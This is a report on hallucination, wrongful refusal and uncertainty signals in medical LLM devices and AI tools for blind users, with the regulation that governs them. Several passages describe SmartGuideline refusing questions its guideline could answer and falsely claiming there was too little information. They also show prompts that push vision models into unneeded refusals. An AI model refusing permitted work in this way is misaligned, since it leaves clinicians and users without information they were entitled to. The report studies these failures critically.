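Finding no major hallucinations in 333 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. A service that answered 1,000 questions a day could therefore give about nine seriously misleading answers in that time.

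GPT-4o's error rate is less certain because its sample was smaller. Six errors in 80 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 16%, and the evaluators had calculated that they needed at least 203 answers from each system. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. If six errors were distributed at random among all 413 answers, all six would fall in GPT-4o's 80 only about once in 22,000 times.

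The two documents give different sizes for the first test. The programme report lists 413 answers from SmartGuideline instead of 333, which lowers the share of refusals to 8.5%. Since 413 is the sum of 333 and 80, the higher figure may count GPT-4o's answers twice.

The first version refused so often partly because it could search only NICE guidelines, while many questions concerned medicines. It also struggled with small changes in wording. Adding medicine data improved its performance significantly, and the later version refused about as rarely as GPT-4o. Some refusals still depended on phrasing. For example, the system could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria".

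Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations in the later test, 12 involved correct information that the underlying source did not support, seven involved factual errors, and eight cited the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one group. Counting only factual errors, GPT-4o made seven and SmartGuideline made none. If each error were equally likely to come from either system, all seven would come from GPT-4o about once in 130 tries. SmartGuideline's advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than it looks when all 23 hallucinations are counted. GPT-4o is also an old baseline, and the test does not show how SmartGuideline compares with current assistants that can search guidelines themselves.

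The developers also asked the later system 1,000 questions ten times each and found that its answers varied mostly in phrasing. They had set the first version to always choose the most likely next word, which makes answers repeatable by design. The programme report gives a "semantic entropy" of 7, but the maximum for ten answers is 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, so this figure must measure something else.

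### Why a wrongful refusal is also a risk

MHRA's programme report gives refusals the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a system that produces no information gives nobody a basis for a clinical decision. But according to MHRA, workshop participants had argued that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as false information, especially if the clinician does not know that something is missing.

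The workshop's view is more convincing, because the clinician still has to make the decision. A doctor who gets no referral criteria may search elsewhere, which takes time, or rely on memory and fail to refer the patient. SmartGuideline's wrongful refusals were also false, since they reported that there was too little information when the guideline had the answer. If it refused correctly on 35 questions and wrongly on 35 others, a doctor who took a refusal to mean that no guidance existed would be wrong half the time.

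The first version of SmartGuideline had 7.5 percentage points fewer major hallucinations than GPT-4o but 10.5 points more wrongful refusals, so it did less harm overall only if a hallucination was more than 1.4 times as harmful as a refusal. That is probably true for questions about doses, but it is less clear in an emergency, when a delay can be as dangerous as a mistake. The later version had 23 fewer hallucinations and two more refusals in equal samples, so it did less harm under almost any weighting of the two errors.

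Refusals also need to give a reason that the clinician can act on. A clinician who reads "I could not match your question to a guideline" might rephrase the question, but "The guideline does not cover this" would not prompt them to.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Uncertainty estimates can help clinicians only if they change what clinicians do. Several experiments measure doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice, which is the problem a warning would have to solve. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

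| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Telling clinicians to use their judgement is therefore a weak safeguard, because these radiologists were experts in the judgement required. However, the suggestions were simulated, and their error rate may not match that of a working product.

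The same pattern appears with other tools. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the system's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They also reported somewhat more confidence with the system on than off, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The developers plan to display the model's certainty beside its suggestions.

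*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, suggests where such a display might help. Wrong advice from the AI system led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly at a rate of 16.4%. In those cases the examiners were less confident, and the system's predictions were often unstable (45.8%). A warning based on that instability might have stopped some of the changes, but the study did not test one.

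More information about a system can also reduce trust when its advice is right. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which the AI was always correct. Clinicians' trust averaged 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule, 4.65 for an AI display with performance figures and 4.62 for one showing which factors contributed to the result. Clinicians who agreed more with the AI also ordered more tests. The review rates the evidence on referrals and testing as very low certainty.

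Trials show that a good LLM does not automatically improve a doctor's decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. General-practice trainees interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said LLMs made them feel less uncertain, mainly by confirming what they already thought. One called this "a false sense of security". The model's agreement is weak evidence for a diagnosis if the doctor's question already suggests it.

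### What makes medicine difficult for these methods

Experts often disagree about the right answer. On PubMedQA, a single human annotator matched the reference answers 78.0% of the time and GPT-6 Sol matched them 78.2% of the time, so some of the model's apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Radiologists also disagree about what counts as an error. In *RadCLARE*, readers who checked 1,000 reports had an agreement of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If about half the reports had contained errors, the readers would have agreed on nearly nine in ten. Labels of this quality cannot support a claimed error rate of 1% unless the disputed cases are reviewed further.

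Before ordering a test, doctors also need to estimate the pre-test probability, which is the chance that the patient has the disease given what is already known. This is a different quantity from a model's confidence in its answer. *Position Paper on Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao et al., 2024) tested three ways of extracting the pre-test probability from Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B and found limitations in all of them.

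An error in the pre-test probability affects the diagnosis. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, a patient whose pre-test probability was 1% has an 8% chance of having the disease, while a patient whose pre-test probability was 10% has a 50% chance. A model can therefore be right to answer "probably not" for both patients before the test and still mislead the doctor about what the result means.

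When information is missing, the useful output is often a list of the diagnoses that are still possible. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports on a study of 29 cases in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at building and maintaining such a list. A model can therefore be highly confident in one diagnosis without having considered another that a simple blood test would reveal.

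Rare diseases barely affect average measures of reliability. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a model that always misses it loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and its calibration hardly changes. To show that a monitor misses at most 1% of such cases, developers would have to test it on about 300 patients with the disease and find no misses. They would need the ordinary records of about three million patients to find that many, so they have to collect rare cases deliberately.

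Equally likely errors can also do very different amounts of harm. 2 Minute Medicine's *GPT-4 performing with superior scores on medical oncology examination questions* summarises a study in which reviewers judged that 18.2% of a model's wrong answers had a high likelihood of harming a patient and 63.6% had a medium likelihood. There were few wrong answers, so the 18.2% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

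The threshold for referring an answer to a doctor should therefore depend on how much harm an error could cause, as with the urgent and routine messages earlier. A 1% chance of missing a heart attack may call for a review even when the same chance of misnaming a harmless rash does not.

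## What do medical device regulators ask for?

No general rule in the UK, the EU or the US requires a medical device built on an LLM to estimate the uncertainty of each answer. The law requires manufacturers to keep the risk of harm acceptably low, and a runtime estimate is one way to do that. Advisers to regulators have also made non-binding suggestions that systems include confidence scores and a way to abstain.

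### When an LLM counts as a medical device

Whether an LLM is a medical device depends mainly on its purpose. According to MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify in Great Britain if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a company has adapted for a medical purpose, or claims can serve one, probably does qualify. EU and US law also define devices by their intended use.

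The same model can therefore be regulated in one product and not in another. An app sold for checking doses would probably count as a medical device, but an app that describes any photograph probably would not, even if some people use it to read medicine labels.

Some tools made for clinicians are also exempt. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a news article from HTN, describes recent MHRA guidance on software that listens to consultations. Under this guidance, products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. The clinician's review is the main safeguard, but even experts often accepted wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

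LLMs that qualify as medical devices get no special treatment. The MHRA warns that many open-source models will count as "software of unknown provenance" when a manufacturer builds them into a device. The usual standard for medical software calls for records of how developers built each component, but for these models the records may not exist or may belong to someone else. The manufacturer then has to rely more on tests of the finished product.

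### From a wrong answer to an injury

Manufacturers usually meet their duty to manage risk by following ISO 14971, an international standard. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability has two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. P2 is the probability that this situation causes harm. For an app that reads medicine labels, the hazard is a misread dose, the hazardous situation is a person acting on the misread dose, and the harm is the resulting injury.

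A runtime estimate lowers P1 by stopping some errors before anyone acts on them. If e is the model's error rate, m the share of errors the monitor misses and u the share of those that the user acts on, then for each answer

P1 = e × m × u

Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, users act on half of the errors that reach them, and P2 is 1%. Without a monitor, the probability of harm is 2.5 in 10,000. A monitor that misses 20% of errors lowers it to 0.5 in 10,000 but doesn't change the severity of an overdose.

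Withholding answers also creates a new risk, which ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to assess. If the monitor withholds 20% of answers, and one in 2,000 of the people affected is harmed by missing a dose, withholding adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 and brings the total to 1.5 in 10,000. If the two harms are equally severe, this cancels half the monitor's benefit.

The monitor could also raise u, because people may check an answer less carefully when it carries no warning. Participants in MHRA's 2025 workshop on hallucinations pointed out that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. A manufacturer could measure this by testing the device with users, including cases where the monitor misses an error.

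ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce risk, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information for the user. Software that blocks a doubtful answer is a protective measure, whereas a displayed confidence score is only information. The ranking fits the experiments described earlier, in which displaying uncertainty often failed to improve people's decisions.

### A simulation of P1 and P2

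Manufacturers rarely have data from which to estimate P1 and P2 for a new LLM product. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* of risk from LLMs in healthcare describes a way to estimate them before release, using the example of a chatbot talking to a user who may be suicidal.

The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to detect suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and conversations that had begun to resemble therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the test data and psychiatrists checked them. The researchers estimated the two probabilities from the models' false-negative rates, the shares of such cases that the models missed.

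| Quantity | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.0 in 100 million | 2.6 in 10,000 | 13,000 |
| P2 | 7.1 in 100,000 | 9.6 in 1,000 | 135 |

Multiplying the two lowest estimates gives a probability of harm of about 1.4 in a trillion, and multiplying the two highest gives 2.5 in a million. These are outer limits, since the extremes of P1 and P2 may come from different models. Larger models generally did better, with notable exceptions.

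The lowest value of P1 is too small to confirm by testing, which would take 150 million tests without a failure by the 3/p rule. The figure therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that synthetic conversations resemble real ones. Gemini made frequent errors when generating messages with suicidal thoughts and therapy-like conversations, the cases that matter most here, although the psychiatrists' checks should have caught many of these errors.

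The paper presents simulation as a way to make assumptions explicit and find where real-world evidence is needed, not as a replacement for a regulator's judgement. A manufacturer could use the same method to test a runtime uncertainty estimate. If the chatbot referred uncertain messages to a person, the false-negative rate would fall, and the simulation would show how much this lowered P1.

### What the law requires

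In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Manufacturers must manage those risks throughout the device's life and have evidence that it performs as intended. The regulations apply safety requirements from an older EU directive, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks first by design and then by protective measures, "including alarms if necessary". The EU's current Medical Device Regulation (MDR) contains the same wording.

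This is the closest British or EU device law comes to requiring a runtime estimate. If a label reader sometimes misreads doses and a monitor could catch many of the errors, the manufacturer would need a good reason to leave the monitor out. A barcode lookup that avoids the misreadings could be one, because the law covers the remaining risk and does not prescribe a method for reducing it.

Manufacturers must also monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Without a runtime monitor, they depend largely on users to notice errors. The public and health workers can report problems with medicines and devices through the Yellow Card scheme, but participants in the MHRA's workshop warned that many clinicians may not know it also covers software and AI.

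Two further standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case for health software in England's National Health Service (NHS). Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards do not define what evidence an AI system should provide about its transparency or about changes in its performance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Gigiu notes that Article 13 requires providers to give information to the organisations that use their systems. This information includes the accuracy found in tests, which is a design-time figure. Other articles require an appropriate level of accuracy and a design that lets people oversee the system and guard against over-reliance. None of these articles requires a confidence score for each output.

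Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, they do not yet apply in December 2026, but the duties in the MDR already do.

US law requires evidence that a device is safe and effective or, for many products, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, so it could encourage manufacturers to estimate uncertainty at runtime but would not by itself require them to.

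### What advisers recommend

The most specific British advice comes from the AI Airlock, the MHRA programme that tested SmartGuideline. Participants in the 2025 workshop suggested that a system balance hallucinations against wrongful refusals by returning confidence scores, citing its sources and being able to answer "insufficient information". Alternatively, they suggested that manufacturers publish hallucination and omission rates and the conditions that make these errors more likely. The MHRA describes the workshop report as an overview of findings, not a formal policy position.

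Published rates are design-time figures, so they would help a hospital choose a product but not a clinician judge a single answer. The advice also sets no standard for the quality of a confidence score, so a product could follow it even if its scores were as overconfident as GPT-6 Sol's on MetaMedQA. A stricter recommendation would require manufacturers to measure how many errors the score fails to flag in the product's intended use.

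Some participants also proposed matching supervision to risk. They would require human oversight wherever an error could be severe, require close supervision when an LLM writes or summarises clinical documents, and allow it more freedom in administrative work. They also classed "patient engagement" as low risk, which is questionable because a patient may be less able than a clinician to notice a wrong answer.

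The FDA heard similar suggestions in November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss devices that use generative AI. An outside expert's presentation, *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), included a hypothetical "uncertainty report" to accompany an automated radiology report. The example described the model as "moderately certain" of its determination. As the research on hedging words showed, such a phrase is useful only if the manufacturer has checked how often the model is right when the phrase appears.

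Bitterman also told the committee that developers cannot rely on human oversight alone, and that no reliable automated method exists for evaluating answers to realistic patient questions. The recommended checks after release included regularly testing the system on a fixed but up-to-date set of cases, auditing flagged outputs, and measuring how long people spend reviewing the system's work. A fall in review time could be an early sign of over-reliance, but it could also mean reviewers have become more efficient.

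British policy is moving towards more monitoring after sale. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up as an independent body, published its recommendations in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists among them continuous monitoring in real use and staged authorisation, which would let new models operate under close supervision before full approval. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, said the approach meant "being honest about the uncertainties in these systems" so that patients and clinicians could judge when to question an output.

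Staged authorisation could help manufacturers measure how often a monitor misses the model's errors, because staff who checked the model's answers under close supervision would collect errors from real use.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, but this did not change manufacturers' legal duties. According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices is due by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The MHRA will also consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them. The next phase of the AI Airlock will test ways to monitor devices after sale.

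### How many hallucinations are acceptable?

The workshop participants suggested setting a maximum hallucination rate before approval and monitoring it afterwards. They did not propose a figure, and no single figure would suit every product. The highest acceptable rate of undetected errors depends on what happens next:

highest acceptable rate = acceptable probability of harm / (u × P2)

Suppose the acceptable probability of harm is one in 100,000 per answer and users act on half of the errors they receive. If 1% of those actions cause harm, the system can let through errors in at most 0.2% of its answers. If 10% cause harm, the limit is 0.02%. A manufacturer would need separate limits for harms of different severity and for omissions.

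A small sample cannot reliably show whether a product still meets its limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and a hospital checks 200 answers. A system that hallucinates in 1% of answers will produce four or more hallucinations in 14% of such samples, while a system with a 2% rate will produce three or fewer in 43% of them. Reliably telling these two systems apart takes well over 1,000 checked answers, and testing against a limit of 0.02% would take far more.

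Counting hallucinations also treats them all as equally serious. The participants therefore suggested scoring each one's clinical relevance and later effects as well, and measuring whether explanations help users notice hallucinations. They favoured combining these figures with expert judgement.

### Can a general-purpose model have a fixed intended use?

All these calculations assume that the manufacturer knows what people will use the device for. Onitiu (2025) challenges this assumption in *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*, a summary of a paper written with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Under the MDR, manufacturers start with an intended use, then identify its risks, take measures to reduce them, and set up monitoring. But a medical LLM keeps the general abilities of the model it was built from, so users can prompt it for a purpose that nobody assessed.

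A small amount of unplanned use can make a risk estimate unreliable. Suppose 95% of questions fall within the intended use, and the model gets 1% of those and 20% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is 1.95%, and just over half of the errors come from questions outside the intended use, which a risk assessment confined to the intended use would miss.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that manufacturers work backwards, considering the ways people could foreseeably use the model, along with the risks and trade-offs, before formulating the intended use. Manufacturers could do this under the existing MDR. The proposal would also require closer monitoring, because the model and its uses can change after release.

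One objection is that medicine already copes with this problem, since doctors often use drugs and devices for unapproved purposes. Another is that the foreseeable uses of an LLM are almost unlimited, so assessing them all before sale could be unworkable. Hospitals may also be better placed than manufacturers to see how staff use a system. Participants in MHRA's workshop thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation but needed additional guidance for LLMs, and asked for clearer guidance on "function creep", the gradual spread of a product into new uses.

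Many of the people the Commission consulted wanted more than that. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% saw a need for more monitoring after sale. These figures are opinions and don't measure how often devices fail.

There is a strong case for having manufacturers account for misuse they can predict. If an app is approved for adult doses, for example, parents will probably ask it about doses for their children. The manufacturer can test the app on such questions or block them. For uses that nobody predicted, manufacturers have to rely more on monitoring.

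An uncertainty score alone cannot keep a device within its intended use. The workshop participants were concerned about answers that are factually correct but come from the model's general knowledge, outside the scope of the approved device. A good uncertainty score would rate such an answer as reliable because it is correct. The device therefore needs to check separately whether each question is within its scope, as an uncertainty wrapper does.

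## What has been found in accessibility tools?

Many AI products rely on the user to check the output. This safeguard fails when the product replaces the sense needed for the check. A blind person who uses an app to read a label cannot compare the app's answer with the print, and a deaf person who reads automatic captions cannot compare them with the speech.

Users can still reject answers that make no sense, so the errors they miss tend to be plausible ones. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the US who use AI to describe images. One said an app had mistaken green beans for spark plugs, which is easy to dismiss. Another, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, said an app had described canned pears as canned peaches. Describing peaches as pears could have made him seriously ill. A third began to doubt an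 app's reading of a prescription only because the medicine was taking too long to run out.

Even so, many users depend on these tools for risky tasks. Of the 86 people, 39 said they would usually or almost always use only AI to read a medication label. More than half said they rarely or never check product descriptions with a sighted person. Asking someone takes time and can mean giving up privacy. When privacy mattered most, 48 said they would mostly use only AI.

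### How blind people check an answer

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify an app's output. Many first try an app on things they already know, to learn where it fails. They also check by touch and sound. One person shakes cans to tell beans from tomatoes. Another rejected the description "ice pop" because the package felt like the corn on the cob sold in supermarkets. A third had an app read the extension number of their office phone, called the number to test it and reached the school counsellor instead.

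These checks work well because they do not depend on the photograph, so they are unlikely to repeat the app's mistake. But they cannot distinguish two packages that feel the same, such as 100 mg and 200 mg tablets from one manufacturer. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's errors, even after repeated attempts.

Some people compare the outputs of two apps. When a participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study photographed a room, one app identified an object as a clock and the other identified it as a hat. The disagreement was a useful warning, but the participant could not tell from it which app was right, or whether either was.

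Repeating a question to the same app can be misleading. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani et al., 2025) describes how a blind member of the research team asked the app Be My AI about a radiator's control panel. He switched buttons on and off and reworded his questions to test whether the answers were consistent. He learned that many details were wrong only when his partner looked at the panel. For example, the app had said that the power button was green when it was not lit.

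Tang and colleagues also interviewed 20 blind people and found that they treated information from both AI and human helpers as provisional. Some used AI only when they already had an idea of the answer or when a mistake would not matter. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out the tasks for which a blind person most needs independent help, such as reading an unfamiliar medicine label.

### Product labels in blind people's photographs

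Garg and colleagues also measured how often models fail on photographs taken by blind people. They selected 1,859 pictures of products from VizWiz, a public collection of such photographs. Of these, 729 had no quality problems and 1,130 had at least one, such as blur, rotation or a label partly out of the frame. The researchers could identify the product in every photograph, including those with quality problems.

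Four models described each picture. People marked a description correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "beans" was wrong for a can of light red kidney beans.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One problem | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
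| Several problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. The comparison between rows matters more than the absolute figures. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only on clear photographs would report an error rate of 1.5%, but the rate on photographs with several problems was about 31%. These errors include descriptions that left out the brand as well as false statements.

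The results suggest that photograph quality could serve as a simple runtime signal of uncertainty that needs no access to the model. GPT-4.1 failed on 295 of the 1,859 photographs, or 15.9%. If an app answered only when the photograph had no quality problem, its error rate would fall to 1.5%, but it would answer for only 39% of photographs. Three quarters of the refusals would be unnecessary, because GPT-4.1 described 846 of the 1,130 poor photographs correctly. Allowing one problem per photograph would raise the answer rate to 64% and the error rate to 7.6%.

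A real app would do worse than this. People judged the quality of these photographs, but an app would need an automatic detector, which makes mistakes. The researchers also used only photographs that most judges agreed were clearly good or clearly flawed. An uncertainty wrapper could combine photo quality with other signals to avoid some of the unnecessary refusals.

Refusing to answer because a photograph is poor helps only if the user can take a better one. Six of the 86 people surveyed were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph was not good enough. One participant said of an app's feedback, "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

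### Questions that a video cannot answer

A photograph or video may also lack the answer, in which case the model should say so. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested whether models do this. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI for visual help or would consider it. Respondents' main concern was inaccuracy, and many said they struggled to verify the answers.

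The researchers then tested 12 open models on five tasks: describing images, answering questions about images, reading Braille in images, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. The results on several tasks were poor in ways that matter to blind users. Only one of the eight models tested on Braille could read it to any useful extent. The seven models that accept video recognised everyday objects with 52% to 70% accuracy, but assistive items such as Braille displays with only 21% to 44%.

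For the last task, the researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. A third were about an object's appearance, a third about its position, and a third about something the video did not show. For this third group, the correct response was that the video did not contain enough information. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the video did not show the answer. Another language model scored the answers.

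| Model | Appearance | Position | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| InternVL2.5-MPO | 67.7% | 59.4% | 9.0% |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4% | 46.3% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9% | 58.5% | 12.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 49.7% | 13.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 17.7% |

LLaVA-Video was the best model at describing objects but the worst at recognising when it could not answer, so accuracy on answerable questions is a poor predictor of whether a model will decline when it should.

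The scores may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The instructions for writing unanswerable questions include examples such as "Is there an X in the image?", for which "no" is a reasonable reply if X is absent. The reference answer was still "not enough information", so a model could lose points for a harmless reply.

Telling the models to answer "Not enough information" when necessary helped, but most still scored 50% or less on the unanswerable questions. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved greatly but also began to refuse questions they could have answered. An instruction in the prompt can therefore replace false answers with unnecessary refusals. The wording of the "I don't know" option similarly changed the behaviour of medical models.

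All 12 models were small (3 to 11 billion parameters) and released in 2024, so their scores do not show how current commercial assistants would perform. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), an interview about the study, co-author Anders Søgaard said that the hardest questions receive the most confident answers. The published tests do not establish this, because they measured whether models answered, not how confident they sounded. They do support Søgaard's narrower point that an assistive tool must be able to withhold an answer when the evidence is insufficient.

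### Wording a doubtful caption

If an app gives a doubtful answer anyway, it can indicate how doubtful the answer is. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), using captions from a Microsoft system that predates LLMs. They first watched six blind people read 14 Twitter posts, each with an automatic caption. Four of the captions were completely wrong.

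The participants knew the captions could be wrong, but they often invented explanations to make them fit the posts. One post by Hillary Clinton urged people to prove that the country's best days were not behind it. The photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant guessed that the skateboarder was an old man, which would suit the message, and said she would probably have shared the post. But she had also said that she never shares a picture without first asking someone to look at it. People may therefore verify AI output less often than they say they do in interviews.

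MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each read ten posts with captions in one of four styles. The styles gave either the chance that the caption was right or the chance that it was wrong, as a percentage or in words. For example, the two percentage styles were "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" and "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat".

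Stressing the chance of error made people more sceptical of captions that did not fit the post. They trusted these captions less than they did with the positive wording (an average of 1.8 compared with 2.0 on a three-point scale) and rated the captions less helpful (3.4 compared with 3.8 out of 5). For captions that fitted the post, trust did not differ between the two wordings, and people found the negative wording slightly more helpful. Percentages and words worked about equally well.

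The effects are small, and they may be less certain than reported because the analysis seems to treat several ratings by the same person as independent. For the half of participants who saw confidence expressed in words, the positive and negative phrases also differed in strength. At the lowest confidence level, the positive version was "I'm only sort of confident", while the negative one began "I have absolutely no idea". The stronger wording may have caused some of the added scepticism.

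Good wording also cannot correct a bad estimate. One caption gave a 98% chance that a photograph showed a horse in a green field, but the photograph showed an alligator on a golf course. The negative wording would have put the chance of error at only 2%.

Alharbi and colleagues' participants had mixed opinions about confidence ratings. One thought a low rating for a scanned document would save time by showing that a person needed to read it. Another doubted that an app could calculate its own accuracy without the original document to compare against. A third did not want the extra information, saying, "Either it's working or it's not working." One participant asked for a marker at the doubtful place in the document.

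### Showing where models disagree

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the practice of comparing several apps. Their prototype sends a photograph and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. It can present the nine descriptions in three ways:

- A list gives all nine in full.
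- A combined description merges them and puts the differences in the text, as in "a coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top".
- A summary lists what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produces the combined description. It splits the nine texts into separate facts, groups those about the same thing and shortens the result into the summary. Users can also choose to hear how many responses support each version, as a count for each model, a percentage or a phrase such as "poorly supported".

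Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the prototype on nine difficult images, including a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. Each person saw three images with a single description, three with the list, and three with both the combined description and the summary. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning a false claim, a guess the image could not confirm, or an opinion. The table gives totals for all participants, except in the last two rows.

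| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesses flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average number flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

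People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined description and summary as with a single description, and 4.2 times as many with the list. These ratios include mistaken flags and irrelevant comments. Flags on false claims and guesses alone rose from 18 to 91, or about fivefold.

Participants also doubted a larger number of correct claims when they saw several descriptions. In one case, only some of the models mentioned Romania on a map, and a participant flagged it as unreliable although it was there. But justified doubts increased faster. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 22% of flags were mistaken with a single description, 20% with the list and 13% with the combined description and summary.

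Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more false ones, so the fivefold increase does not mean that people found five times as large a share of the errors. Participants were also asked to look for unreliable claims, which they may do less carefully when they just want to know what is in a bottle. Their lower trust was not necessarily more accurate either, because the study did not compare their ratings with the actual quality of each description.

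Errors that all the models share are a more serious weakness. In both conditions with several descriptions, participants relied on inconsistency for about 95% of their flags. If all nine descriptions misread a dose in the same way, the summary would list the wrong dose under "Agreements". Chen and colleagues did not test this case. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about points that all the models agreed on, so a shared error could be more convincing in the summary than in a single description. The tests of cross-model disagreement described earlier showed that models share many errors.

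Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations over a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. They also tried the system on 18 images of their own, 14 of which involved high stakes, such as healthcare, navigation or the path of a tornado.

### Speech, sound and touch

A sighted reader can skim a page and notice a highlighted word, but a screen reader presents text one word at a time, as speech or Braille, so every warning takes time and the user has to remember it. At 300 words a minute, a screen reader would take 24 seconds to read one 120-word description and 3.6 minutes to read nine. Thirteen of the 15 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues said the list was too much to process, and several struggled to keep track of what the descriptions agreed on.

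The summary helped because it put the disagreements in one place, but people differed on how much detail to add. Five preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and two preferred phrases. Several found phrases such as "moderately supported" ambiguous. Percentages can also mislead, because they give the share of responses that support a claim, not the chance that it is true.

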